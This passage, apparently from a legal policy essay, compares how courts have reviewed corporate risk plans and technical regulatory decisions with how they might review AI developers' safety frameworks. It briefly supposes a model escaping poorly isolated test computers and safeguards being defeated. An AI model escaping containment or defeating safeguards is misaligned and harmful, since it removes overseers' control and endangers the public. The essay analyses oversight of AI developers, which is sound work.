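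An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If its framework reported only that a model poses little risk with its safeguards on, readers could not tell how dangerous the model would be if someone defeated those safeguards. La Poste objected, as a developer surely would, that listing risk factors would reveal confidential information. The judges answered that a risk map can be brief as long as it is precise.

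La Poste also had to prove that it had designed its alert system together with the unions. It produced invitations and slides but no minutes, and the judges would not infer a real exchange of views from a presentation. Its monitoring report gave figures such as the share of women in management and the number of electric vehicles, but the court wanted results closely tied to the plan's own measures.

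La Poste (2025) called the ruling a partial confirmation that had substantially corrected the first court's interpretation of the law. The company said it had already carried out the parts it did not contest. The appeal did not cover the measures for reducing risk, so the judges did not decide how closely a court may examine them.

### TotalEnergies and its customers' emissions

That question came up again in a case against TotalEnergies, the French oil and gas company. Companies report greenhouse gases in three scopes. Scope 1 covers their own sites and vehicles, Scope 2 the electricity they buy, and Scope 3 everything else, including the fuel their customers burn. TotalEnergies dealt with Scopes 1 and 2, about 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, in its 2024 plan and left Scope 3, about 342 million tonnes, to a separate sustainability report.

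On 25 June 2026 the Paris Court of Justice found TotalEnergies' plan incomplete and gave the company six months to add Scope 3 emissions and measures to deal with them. TotalEnergies had argued that it does not control what its customers do. The court replied that someone will inevitably burn the oil a company extracts and sells, and that TotalEnergies can influence the amount through its investments. The company could also "easily quantify" its Scope 3 emissions, having published them since 2016.

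The claimants, four campaign groups and the City of Paris, had also asked the court to make the company cut oil production, or the emissions linked to it, by 37% between 2010 and 2030, and drop any new field on which it had not made a final investment decision. The court refused because the law obliges a company to make proper efforts but not to guarantee a result, and Parliament had left the choice of measures to the company. Judges may check that the measures are concrete, coherent and suited to the risk map, but they may not design them. The court also declined to set an emissions target because the 1.5°C limit is a goal that states had agreed for themselves.

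TotalEnergies (2026) welcomed the refusal the same day and said it would complete its plan partly by drawing on its sustainability report. It could therefore comply with part of the order by copying existing text from that report into the plan.

A month later TotalEnergies announced an appeal. It argues that climate change falls outside the law, a view the public prosecutor shares, and that the law does not cover customers' activities. If it did, the company warned, makers of cars, aircraft and weapons would have to control how people use their products. AI developers would certainly make the same argument about people who misuse their models.

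The order stays in force during the appeal unless a court suspends it, and the case returns to the Paris court on 21 January 2027. According to Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* (2026), the judges might then check only whether the new measures meet the statute's requirements. Or they might decide that they cannot judge whether the measures are adequate without comparing them with recognised paths for cutting emissions, which would bring them close to setting a target. A court that took the second approach with an AI developer could find that the developer's safeguards did not match the dangers the developer had identified.

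A company may also have to pay damages if a gap in its plan leads to harm. In *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l’affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (2026), the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris considered a cosmetics group whose plans for 2017 and 2018 had ignored risks in its own subsidiaries. In 2018 its Turkish subsidiary dismissed workers who had joined a union. The judges found that the parent company knew enough to foresee the danger, and that taking it into account would have prevented the harm. Of the 81 workers who sued, 72 had already accepted a settlement. The other nine received €8,000 between them, and their union received €40,000. These sums are small for a large company, but an AI developer that left a known danger out of its safety framework might face far larger claims on the same reasoning.

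### An order to redesign an app

The Dutch case *Bits of Freedom v Meta* concerned a product rather than a company's plan for managing risk. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to offer at least one feed that does not depend on profiling, meaning predictions from a user's personal data, and to make that choice easy to reach. Meta had such feeds, but Facebook and Instagram users struggled to find them and could not select them permanently. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and sued in Amsterdam after talks with Meta failed.

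On 2 October 2025 the district court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and easy to find, or face a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The judge wanted the change in place before the Dutch elections on 29 October. Meta obtained a suspension until the end of the year, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) accepted that two weeks had been unrealistic. Meta made the changes on 6 January, although technical faults delayed them until mid-March for about 4% of users.

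The appeal judges upheld the order on 10 March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, a tenth of what Bits of Freedom had wanted. They rejected its request for a clearer menu on Instagram's iPhone app, reasoning that users could be expected to understand the existing small downward arrow. Meta no longer contested the breach in this appeal but said it would fight the finding in full proceedings.

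The judges could give such exact instructions because EU legislators had already decided what the product must do. They also acted quickly, treating a claim to stop a continuing breach as inherently urgent. Under the American *Winter* test, the group would have had to show that irreparable harm was likely.

Meta changed its apps for Dutch users, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). The order bound only Meta's Irish company, because the claims against its American parent had failed. A frontier developer's European subsidiary may sell access to a model without having any say in its training. A Dutch judge could therefore change a product in the Netherlands much more easily than a training run in California.

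Private groups might also try this route under the EU's AI Act. Developers would argue that the Act rules out private suits because it gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers. But the Digital Services Act gives the Commission the same exclusive power over the article on feeds without profiling, and the Amsterdam judges heard the claim anyway. These groups would have more difficulty with the AI Act's duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, which is vague and would give a judge much less to enforce than a duty to offer a particular feed.

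### What judges might require of a safety framework

In these cases, judges were more willing to find that a company had a duty, or that its plan had a gap, than to set a numerical target. Only the district court in The Hague set one, and the appeal court overturned its order. Columbia Law School sees the same tendency in climate suits against companies elsewhere. However, there are few rulings so far, and the Shell and TotalEnergies cases are still ongoing.

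If judges treated safety frameworks the same way, claimants would do better to ask for a missing part to be added than for a stricter threshold. If a developer's framework covered only models it was about to release, a court could find that it omitted the dangers of testing, which the attack on Hugging Face made obvious, and order the company to address them. The company would still decide how to isolate its test computers. California already requires developers to publish and follow frameworks covering certain subjects, so its attorney general could make a similar complaint if a required part was missing or too vague.

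Even when judges let a company set the numbers, legislators can object to the duty itself. Columbia Law School reports that New Zealand's government decided to use legislation to end a climate claim against companies before it came to trial.

As with SB 53, a plan can be complete and still be lax. The Hague appeal judges found that Shell had a duty to limit its customers' emissions, but they dismissed the claim because they could not set a percentage for the reduction. If the Paris court takes the narrow approach in January, TotalEnergies could meet its duty with measures that barely affect how much oil it sells.

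### Where the comparison with climate change fails

Climate judges could rely on the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement, which nearly every government had accepted, and on a common accounting standard that measures companies' emissions in tonnes. Even so, the Hague appeal judges could not calculate Shell's share of the emissions cuts. No treaty sets a tolerable yearly chance of an AI disaster. Judges would also find it harder to compare the hacking scores of two developers' models than two companies' emissions, because developers may use different tasks and a score depends on how hard the testers try. An order fixing a risk threshold for an AI developer is therefore even less likely than one fixing a percentage cut for Shell.

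The lack of a target matters less when a court is looking for gaps in a company's plan. No treaty set an acceptable number of accidents among La Poste's drivers, but the judges could still see that its risk map had not identified the danger. The La Poste case is therefore a better precedent for AI than the two oil company cases, even though a postal service poses much smaller risks.

The Paris court also relied on the certainty that customers would burn the oil. Most users of a language model do no harm with it, so a French judge might hold that crimes that some users commit with it do not result from the developer's activities. But an oil company loses control of a barrel once it sells it, while a developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor customers and cut them off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control.

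AI developers would also raise Shell's point about competitors. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The argument has some force when the rival's model is just as capable, but little when the company is the first to reach a dangerous capability, because nobody else can yet supply it.

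In one respect the French procedure suits rare disasters better than climate change, because a court can act on a deficient plan before anything has gone wrong.

But the French procedure has been slow, and developers revise their frameworks often. An early French case against the energy company EDF failed at first because EDF had published a new plan after receiving the formal notice, and a judge held that the claimants had to send a new one. The judges in the TotalEnergies case were more flexible and assessed the company's 2024 plan, although the notice dated from 2019. A legislature that copied the French law for AI would need to state that one notice covers later versions of a framework, or a developer could defeat each claim by publishing an update.

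## How well judges have reviewed technical safety decisions

Judges did not need scientific knowledge to see that La Poste's risk map left out illegal work. A dispute over whether a new model can hack into a bank would be harder to follow. Courts have handled disputes at least as technical since the 1970s, when new American laws on pollution and workplace hazards brought many scientific arguments before them, though sceptics think a dispute like this would be too hard for most judges. In those earlier cases, judges usually reviewed a regulator's decision, but in a few there was none and they had to assess the danger themselves.

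### Lead in petrol

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Lead raised the fuel's octane rating, and about 90% of American petrol contained it. The law let the agency restrict any additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl Corporation and other companies sued. They accepted that lead is poisonous in large amounts and that most of the lead in the air came from cars. But people also absorb lead from food, and children swallow it in old paint. The companies argued that the EPA had not proved that the lead from exhaust did any harm.

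*Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) concerned a rule limiting lead in gasoline. Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies, reviewed the studies and set the rule aside by two votes to one. The majority thought the agency had made "clear errors of judgment". The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four.

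The majority also examined the evidence study by study:

- A comparison of seven cities found no link between the lead in a city's air and the lead in its residents' blood. The EPA replied that diets differ from city to city. It relied on comparisons within each metropolitan area, where people in the centre consistently had more lead in their blood than people in the suburbs.
- Women living 3.7 metres from a busy highway had about a third more lead in their blood than women living further from it.
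- Volunteer prisoners spent 18 weeks in a chamber with about twice as much lead in the air as the most polluted cities had. Their average blood lead rose from about 20 micrograms per 100 grams to 37.

The companies objected that the prisoners had never reached the EPA's warning level of 40. Judge J. Skelly Wright replied that this amounted to criticising the experiment because it "did not continue until the subjects were poisoned". He held that "endanger" means a threat of harm, so the agency could act before anyone proved an injury.

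Later evidence supports the majority. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, as refiners removed lead from petrol and manufacturers removed it from food cans. The first panel had read the same studies closely and would have let lead stay in petrol. The full court decided otherwise by a single vote.

Two judges in the majority drew opposite lessons from this. Chief Judge David Bazelon wrote that close review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable", because judges on either side could always make a simplistic argument sound plausible. He wanted courts to insist on open procedures, so that scientists and the public could find the mistakes. He would still have struck down an irrational decision, but thought judges should be slow to call a highly technical decision irrational.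 He also complained that the EPA's files did not show clearly when each study had arrived and when the public could comment on it, so the court had to work this out itself.

Judge Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them. Judges already learned the necessary science in patent cases, and in reviewing an agency they needed only enough background to tell whether it had reasoned sensibly. He called review without that background "a charade", and summed up his position as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." In his view the first panel had understood the science well enough but had wrongly expected certainty in a field where none was available.

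In the Larkfield example, Bazelon would have asked whether the outside evaluator had enough time and whether the release memo addressed the testers' warning. Leventhal would also have wanted to understand why a model's score rises as testers get better at drawing out its abilities. Leventhal's approach seems better here, because a judge who does not understand this cannot tell whether the warning mattered.

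### Nuclear waste

Bazelon soon had a chance to apply his approach. The federal nuclear regulator had made a rule about how much weight to give radioactive waste when it licensed power plants. A single reactor in Vermont would produce well over 100 pounds of waste a year, and parts of it would need isolation for hundreds of thousands of years. At a two-day hearing on the rule in 1973, campaigners could speak and submit documents but could not cross-examine the regulator's staff. The D.C. Circuit overturned the rule in 1976, mainly because it thought these procedures were inadequate.

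The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling 7–0 in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). It held that courts may almost never demand procedures that the statute does not require. The Court reasoned that if judges could decide afterwards that a hearing should have included cross-examination, agencies would hold a full trial every time to protect themselves. It criticized a companion ruling against a plant in Michigan even more harshly. The lower court had sent the plant's permit back seven years after the application, partly because an expert committee's report mentioned "other problems" without explaining them to lay readers. The Court added that Congress and the states should decide whether to use nuclear power at all.

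The decision ended Bazelon's approach but left Leventhal's largely intact. According to the D.C. Bar, courts by then required agencies to disclose the data behind a rule and to answer significant comments on it.

The waste rule itself came back to the US Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), after more than ten years of rulemaking and litigation (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected the country to bury its waste in beds of salt several hundred metres down, and told licensing boards to assume that none would ever leak after the site was sealed. It admitted that water might get in and carry radioactive material out, but thought this unlikely. The lower court called the assumption arbitrary because it kept these uncertainties out of every licensing decision.

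The justices upheld the assumption by eight votes to none. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted that the Commission had made it for a limited purpose and was not choosing a site or a technology. She also noted that the Commission had been pessimistic elsewhere, assuming that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before sealing. Finally, she wrote that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

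A developer whose safety case came before a court would quote that last phrase. Taken alone, it oddly implies that judges should check a decision least when the decision-maker knows least. But the Commission had published its uncertainties and explained why they did not matter for an individual licence. It also had no financial interest in the plants it licensed, whereas a developer profits from its own releases.

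In *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), the D.C. Circuit faulted the Commission for assuming that a permanent repository for commercial reactor waste would open when necessary, without studying what would happen if none ever did. The judges identified this omission without calculating any risk themselves. The Commission then stopped issuing final reactor licences for about two years while it did the study. The United States has still not opened such a repository.

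### How much evidence the law demands

Judges can also set the standard of evidence too high, which delays protection. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses. OSHA assumed that no dose of a carcinogen is safe and did not estimate how many workers the lower limit would save.

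In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down OSHA's new benzene limit of one part per million. Four of the five justices held that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk" at the existing limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would plainly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA could decide where to draw the line between these risks and could use cautious assumptions. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected, for the four dissenters, that Congress had not asked for such a finding and that it was not yet scientifically possible to produce the numbers. OSHA later produced estimates and adopted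 the same limit in 1987.

The judges in the lead and benzene cases understood the science about equally well. The outcomes differed mostly because of how they read the two statutes. The lead statute referred to danger, while the benzene statute referred to what was "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. A future AI regulator with a vague statute would be in OSHA's position, because nobody has reliable figures for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Legislators who want the regulator to act without such figures would have to write that into the law.

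In *State Farm*, decided less than three weeks after *Baltimore Gas*, the justices were unanimous about airbags but split five to four over the road-safety agency's claim that it could not tell whether detachable automatic belts would increase belt use. The majority pointed out, in an argument any driver could follow, that an ordinary belt stays off until the driver fastens it, while an automatic one stays on until somebody detaches it. The agency had ignored this difference, which favours belt use because many people leave the belt as it is. The four dissenters found the agency's explanation adequate and thought a new president's officials could reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently.

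### The rules since 2024

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old rule under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now interpret statutes for themselves, though they still defer to an agency's findings of fact and policy choices. A year later, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* showed how far that deference extends. A federal agency had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the study needed a fuller account of the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0 and told courts to give agencies substantial deference on what such a study covers and in how much detail.

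If Congress passed a law on frontier AI, judges would decide whether the word "deploy" covered a company's in-house use of a model, but they would largely accept the regulator's view on whether test results showed that the model was dangerous. Congress could also give the regulator some room to interpret the law by using a word such as "reasonable", which *Loper Bright* allows.

### When judges weighed the danger themselves

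Judges cannot defer to a regulator's decision when the government sues a polluter directly. Reserve Mining, an iron-ore company, dumped about 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior from its plant in Minnesota. In 1973 scientists reported asbestos-like fibres in the drinking water that Duluth drew from the lake. Workers who inhaled asbestos often developed cancer, but nobody knew whether swallowing it was harmful. After a trial of about nine months, Judge Miles Lord ordered the plant to stop discharging at once, which closed it and put about 3,000 people out of work. An appeals court suspended his order two days later.

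The evidence of harm was thin when the appeals judges gave their full ruling in *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975). As the D.C. Circuit summarised it a year later in the lead case, a court-sponsored study had found no fibres in the bodies of long-time residents, the animal experiments were ambiguous, and it was only a theory that swallowed fibres had caused asbestos workers' stomach cancers. The appeals judges still found a "reasonable medical concern" and ordered the company to end the pollution. Because nobody had shown that harm was imminent, they gave it reasonable time to move its waste onto land, which it did by 1980. They later removed Lord from the case for bias against the company.

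The appeals court handled the uncertainty sensibly. It acted without requiring proof of deaths, but it matched the speed of the remedy to the likelihood of harm. If a developer's test computers were poorly isolated, a judge could likewise order better isolation within weeks and halt the tests only if there were signs of an escape.

The fluoride case, which Judge Edward Chen decided against the EPA in 2024, is a less encouraging example. American water systems aim for 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per litre. Chen took four milligrams as the level at which the evidence showed harm, which was a high figure and so favoured the EPA. The agency's usual practice is to keep exposure at least ten times lower than the harmful level, which would mean 0.4 milligrams. The actual margin was

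4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 5.7

The reasoning was clear, and Chen had borrowed the method from the EPA itself. He left the agency to choose its response.

In *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), decided in May 2026, the Ninth Circuit cancelled Chen's ruling because he had taken over the case from the parties. After a first trial in 2020, he had declined to decide and put the case on hold for a year and a half to wait for a government review of the research that both sides had agreed not to use. When the parties asked him to rule on the evidence from the first trial, he refused and later held a second one. The appeals judges told him to decide on the first trial's evidence alone. They did not consider whether fluoride is harmful, and Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* (2026) calls their decision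 "important, but narrow". In E&E News's *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*, the campaigners' lawyer said the agency had not disputed Chen's finding on the merits.

The litigation may continue. In August the campaigners requested an extension until 19 October to petition the Supreme Court, and said they had also asked the Ninth Circuit to clarify its ruling (Food & Water Watch, *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

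A scientist would probably think Chen was right to wait for the best review of the evidence, but American courts expect the parties to supply the facts and the judge to stay neutral. In a similar case about an AI model, a judge could end up ruling in 2032 on tests from 2026 of a model the company had long since replaced. A statute creating merits review of AI decisions would need to let the judge call for new evidence. Ordinary judicial review avoids the problem because the court considers whether the decision was sound given what the company knew at the time.

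### The collider and the end of the world

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a science writer, sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the border of France and Switzerland. They feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), that September, two weeks after the machine's first test. According to the ABA Journal's *Judge Tosses Doomsday Lawsuit for Lack of Jurisdiction*, the judge held that she had no jurisdiction because the American contribution to the project was too small. Zyga (2010), in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, reports that the case failed again two years later because the plaintiffs had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and the US government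 did not control the collider. CERN, which runs the collider, is immune from suit in its member states, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010).

The Large Hadron Collider has run for years without harming anyone, as its physicists predicted, but no judge ever examined their safety argument. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) asks what a court should have done if it had reached the question of safety. The usual legal tools give little help. If the possible loss is the whole Earth, Learned Hand's formula would forbid the experiment however small the probability. Expert witnesses are also a problem, because most people qualified to judge the physics belong to the community that wants the experiment.

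Johnson, a law professor, suggested that judges could look at how the experts had reached their conclusion, asking how settled the underlying theory was, how likely the calculations were to contain mistakes, and whether the organisation's culture or interests might have affected its judgment. CERN's argument had changed over time. Physicists at first thought the collider could not make black holes, then argued that any it made would evaporate at once, and later added that stars had survived similar collisions for billions of years.

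Even without being able to rerun the tests, a judge could ask an AI developer whether the people who wrote the safety case stood to gain from the release, whether the argument changed when testers disproved an earlier version, and whether anyone outside the company tried to refute it. These questions are better suited to deciding how much deference a company deserves than to deciding whether its model is safe, because a team's honesty or bias doesn't determine whether its conclusions are correct.

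In a later article, *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Johnson (2016) pointed out that American law lets government agencies decide whether the risks of their own experiments are acceptable, even when an experiment might kill millions. He explored when the law should allow private lawsuits against them. Developers testing dangerous models have much the same freedom, and unlike agencies they are also under competitive pressure.

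### An antibiotic in animal feed

European judges have a rule for decision-makers who overrule their own scientists. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to speed their growth. Ministers feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, spread to people, and make a related human medicine useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had reviewed the evidence and found no immediate risk. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, challenged the ban in court.

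In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin as an additive in animal feed. The court held that officials may act before the science is certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, and that they must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. They may reject their experts' conclusion if they give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. The judges read the expert committee's report in detail and accepted that the Council could rely on parts of the report's analysis while rejecting its conclusion.

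The rule about reasons would work well when a company's executives overrule its testers. Larkfield's one-sentence memo would fail, and a memo that answered the testers point by point would probably pass. The judges also gave a justification that would not help a developer. They said scientists have expertise but no democratic legitimacy, so politically responsible institutions must decide how much risk the public should bear.

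### How often agencies win

Individual cases may be unrepresentative, so American scholars have also counted results. Richard Pierce's *What Do the Studies of Judicial Review of Agency Actions Mean?* (2011) combined earlier research and found that courts uphold agencies about 70% of the time. The rate was 64% under the arbitrary-and-capricious test and 66% when judges were supposed to decide the question afresh, so the official standard of review apparently mattered less than lawyers assume.

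Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein found that judges' politics affected how they reviewed agency decisions. Their study, *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), covered appeals court votes on decisions by the EPA and the federal labour regulator. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were far more likely to find a decision arbitrary if it was conservative, such as a weak pollution rule, and judges appointed by Republicans were far more likely to do so if it was liberal. The effect was strongest when presidents of the same party had appointed all three judges on a panel. Miles and Sunstein did not think politics dominated the votes, but they argued that the finding might justify less strict review.

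In *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* (2018), Kent Barnett, Christina Boyd and Christopher Walker examined more than 1,600 appeals court rulings on how agencies had read their statutes. Political differences in the rulings were considerably smaller when judges applied the deferential rule that *Loper Bright* has since abolished, so politics may now have more influence on questions of law.

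None of these studies shows whether the judges were right. Companies and campaigners choose which decisions to challenge, and an agency that wins 70% of its cases may have deserved to win more or fewer. But the findings are a good reason to have three judges rather than one decide whether to set aside a major release, preferably judges appointed by presidents of different parties.

### Experts, specialist courts and audits

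A court can appoint its own expert. In the Reserve Mining litigation, Arnold Brown, a Mayo Clinic pathologist, advised the judges and testified as a neutral witness. He told them that the evidence did not prove harm by scientific standards but that, as a doctor, he did not want a known carcinogen in drinking water. This let the judges separate what the science showed from how cautious to be. In 1996 a federal judge handling thousands of claims over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the research. They reported in 1998 that the research did not show that the implants caused immune system diseases, which badly weakened the claimants' case.

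Judges seldom appoint their own experts. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about a fifth of federal trial judges had ever done so. In an AI case, they would also struggle to find an expert without ties to a developer, because so much of the relevant knowledge is held within the companies.

Specialist courts have experts among their members. At the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal, a lawyer usually sits with members who may be economists or accountants, and companies can appeal on the merits against findings that they broke competition law. In 2016 the competition regulator fined Pfizer and a distributor, Flynn, about £90 million over steep increases in the price of an epilepsy drug. The tribunal overturned the finding of abuse in 2018 because the regulator had applied the wrong test. The regulator issued a new decision in 2022. In 2024, eight years after the original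 fines, the tribunal found mistakes in the new decision too, but it decided the case itself, ruled against the companies and set fines of nearly £70 million. The tribunal also used to hear merits appeals against the telecoms regulator, until Parliament replaced them with judicial review in 2017.

Sweden's environmental courts include judges with technical training. In January 2018, one of these courts advised the government not to approve a nuclear waste repository until the company had resolved doubts about whether its copper canisters would corrode. The radiation safety regulator had recommended approval. The company supplied more evidence, and the government approved the project in 2022. The court was advising ministers, not reviewing a decision, but its members evidently understood the engineering well enough to find a specific weakness.

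Specialist courts can become too close to the industry they judge. Congress set up a Commerce Court in 1910 to review the railway regulator. Critics accused it of favouring the railways, the Senate removed one of its judges over his business dealings with them, and Congress abolished it in 1913. A tribunal that heard only AI cases would face the same danger, since its members would probably come from a few companies. The British tribunal reduces this risk by hearing cases from many industries.

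Judges could also rely on auditors. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes this for government agencies that use AI to make decisions. An agency would keep a dossier on each system, covering its data, its performance, attempts to make it fail, and every later change. If the agency had met defined audit standards and obtained independent verification, the court would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. If not, the court would be more sceptical. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw the audit missed. Caputo reasons that a court cannot judge whether an air pollution model has the right settings, but can judge whether the agency validated and monitored it properly.

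Caputo calls this "deference to audit", and it would transfer fairly easily to developers, whose safety frameworks were among the models for the dossier. Larkfield would lose the presumption because its evaluator had only two days. A company that had completed a proper audit would keep the presumption, so companies would have a reason to arrange audits before release.

The proposal depends on good auditors, however. Caputo accepts that an agency's internal auditors may share its blind spots, and would add outside checks by bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. No public body has that role for AI companies in the United States, and private auditors would have the same conflict of interest as private verifiers. An auditor can also confirm that a company ran its tests correctly without checking whether it tested for the right danger.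 Judges should therefore apply the presumption only to how the company carried out its tests, not to what it chose to leave out.

### What the regulators had

Most of this record comes from regulators with settled methods and public files, which frontier developers lack. In the lead case, both sides measured exposure in micrograms of lead in the blood. The EPA opened its health documents to the public as they arrived, held three rounds of comment, and explained its decision in about 10,000 words. Scientists had argued about the evidence in public for almost three years before the judges saw it. Tests of AI models are much newer, and developers change them often.

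The nuclear waste dispute is closer to AI in one respect, because the Commission was predicting events that nobody had observed. Even so, the public could read the staff's studies and the Commission's account of what might go wrong. The collider dispute is closer still, because the organisation that wanted to run the experiment also assessed its safety. No court in that dispute got as far as considering the evidence.

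Judges also heard from well-informed opponents of the rule. The lead companies employed scientists, ran their own studies and attacked the weaknesses in the EPA's case, so the court heard strong arguments on both sides. A group challenging the release of an AI model would usually have no experiments of its own on the unreleased version and no access to the developer's internal results, so even a judge who understood the science might hear only the developer's side.

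## Whether review makes decisions safer or only better documented

Judges see very few of the decisions they have power to review. American appeals courts review fewer than 2% of immigration decisions, according to *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law* (Walker and Saywell, 2019). Review therefore matters mostly through its effect on officials who know that a judge might read their files. These officials may think harder about a decision, or only write a longer defence of it. They may also stop making the kinds of decision that people challenge, as many American lawyers believe federal regulators did.

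### Ossification

Ossification is the claim that making a federal rule has become so laborious that agencies regulate too slowly or give up. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, used the word at a Duke Law School symposium in 1990. Thomas McGarity, a law professor, made the full argument two years later. He wrote that when judges check an agency's reasoning closely, the agency must assemble an enormous record before acting. He also blamed Congress and the White House, but he blamed the courts most. Richard Pierce added that an agency will make few rules if it expects each one to take five to ten years and then have an even chance of being struck down in court.

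The standard example is the road-safety agency that lost *State Farm*, and Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst told its history in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990). Congress had wanted the agency to write safety standards for new cars, and manufacturers challenged many of them. In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted that the agency could require airbags but sent the rule back because it had not specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough to give repeatable results. Mashaw and Harfst counted six defeats in twelve cases about rules, but only one in a case about a recall. From the mid-1970s the agency wrote few new standards and relied on recalls, which make manufacturers repair defects in cars they have already sold. A standard can make every new car safer, but Mashaw and Harfst doubted that recalls saved many lives.

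Politics probably contributed too. In 1974, after drivers complained, Congress barred the agency from requiring a device that kept a car from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts.

The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos went worse. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency ordered a phased ban on almost all products containing it. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act then required the EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection, and the judges held that it had gone straight to a ban without properly assessing milder measures. They also thought some of the bans cost far too much for each life saved, remarking that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings.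 Another objection was about safety: the EPA had not properly examined whether cars with substitute brakes would crash more often.

The EPA did not rewrite the ban, and it issued no further ban on an existing chemical under that power until 2019, three years after Congress had removed the "least burdensome" requirement. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still entering the country. But the EPA had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals in the fifteen years before the ruling, so the statute was already hard to use. Meanwhile American manufacturers gave up most uses of asbestos anyway, partly because they feared damages claims.

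### Measuring the slowdown

We cannot tell what happened to rulemaking in general from two agencies that lost important cases. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) collected the rules that the US Department of the Interior, whose responsibilities include federal land and wildlife, proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990. They compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, when ossification had supposedly set in.

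| | Up to 1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules proposed per year (from 1955) | 72 | 111 |
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final rules issued within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final rules issued within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department made more rules and did not abandon a larger share of them, but it took longer to finish them and explained them in much more detail. Only 17 rules, fewer than 1%, took five years or more. In 1959 a typical final rule told the public only that officials had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986 the Park Service answered comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, in nearly 6,000 words. The later documents are certainly better, but Yackee and Yackee did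 not try to measure whether the rules in them are better too.

They also admit several weaknesses. They measure time from when an agency publishes a proposal, so they miss any years that officials spent preparing it for fear of a lawsuit. Much of the growth came from the wildlife service's work under one new statute, the Endangered Species Act. The department may also be less affected than agencies that write the most technical rules. And nobody knows how many rules it would have made if judges had been less strict. McGarity told them over dinner that he was really claiming that rulemaking is worse than it should be, whether or not it has become worse over time.

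Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) covered every federal agency actively writing rules from 1983 to 2006 and also largely rejected the ossification thesis. Extra procedures seemed to speed rules up, although this effect faded or reversed as proposals aged. However, the data begin after ossification supposedly set in, so there is no earlier period for comparison. A later Cato Institute article, *What Regulatory Ossification*, uses broader data and concludes that there is no government-wide problem.

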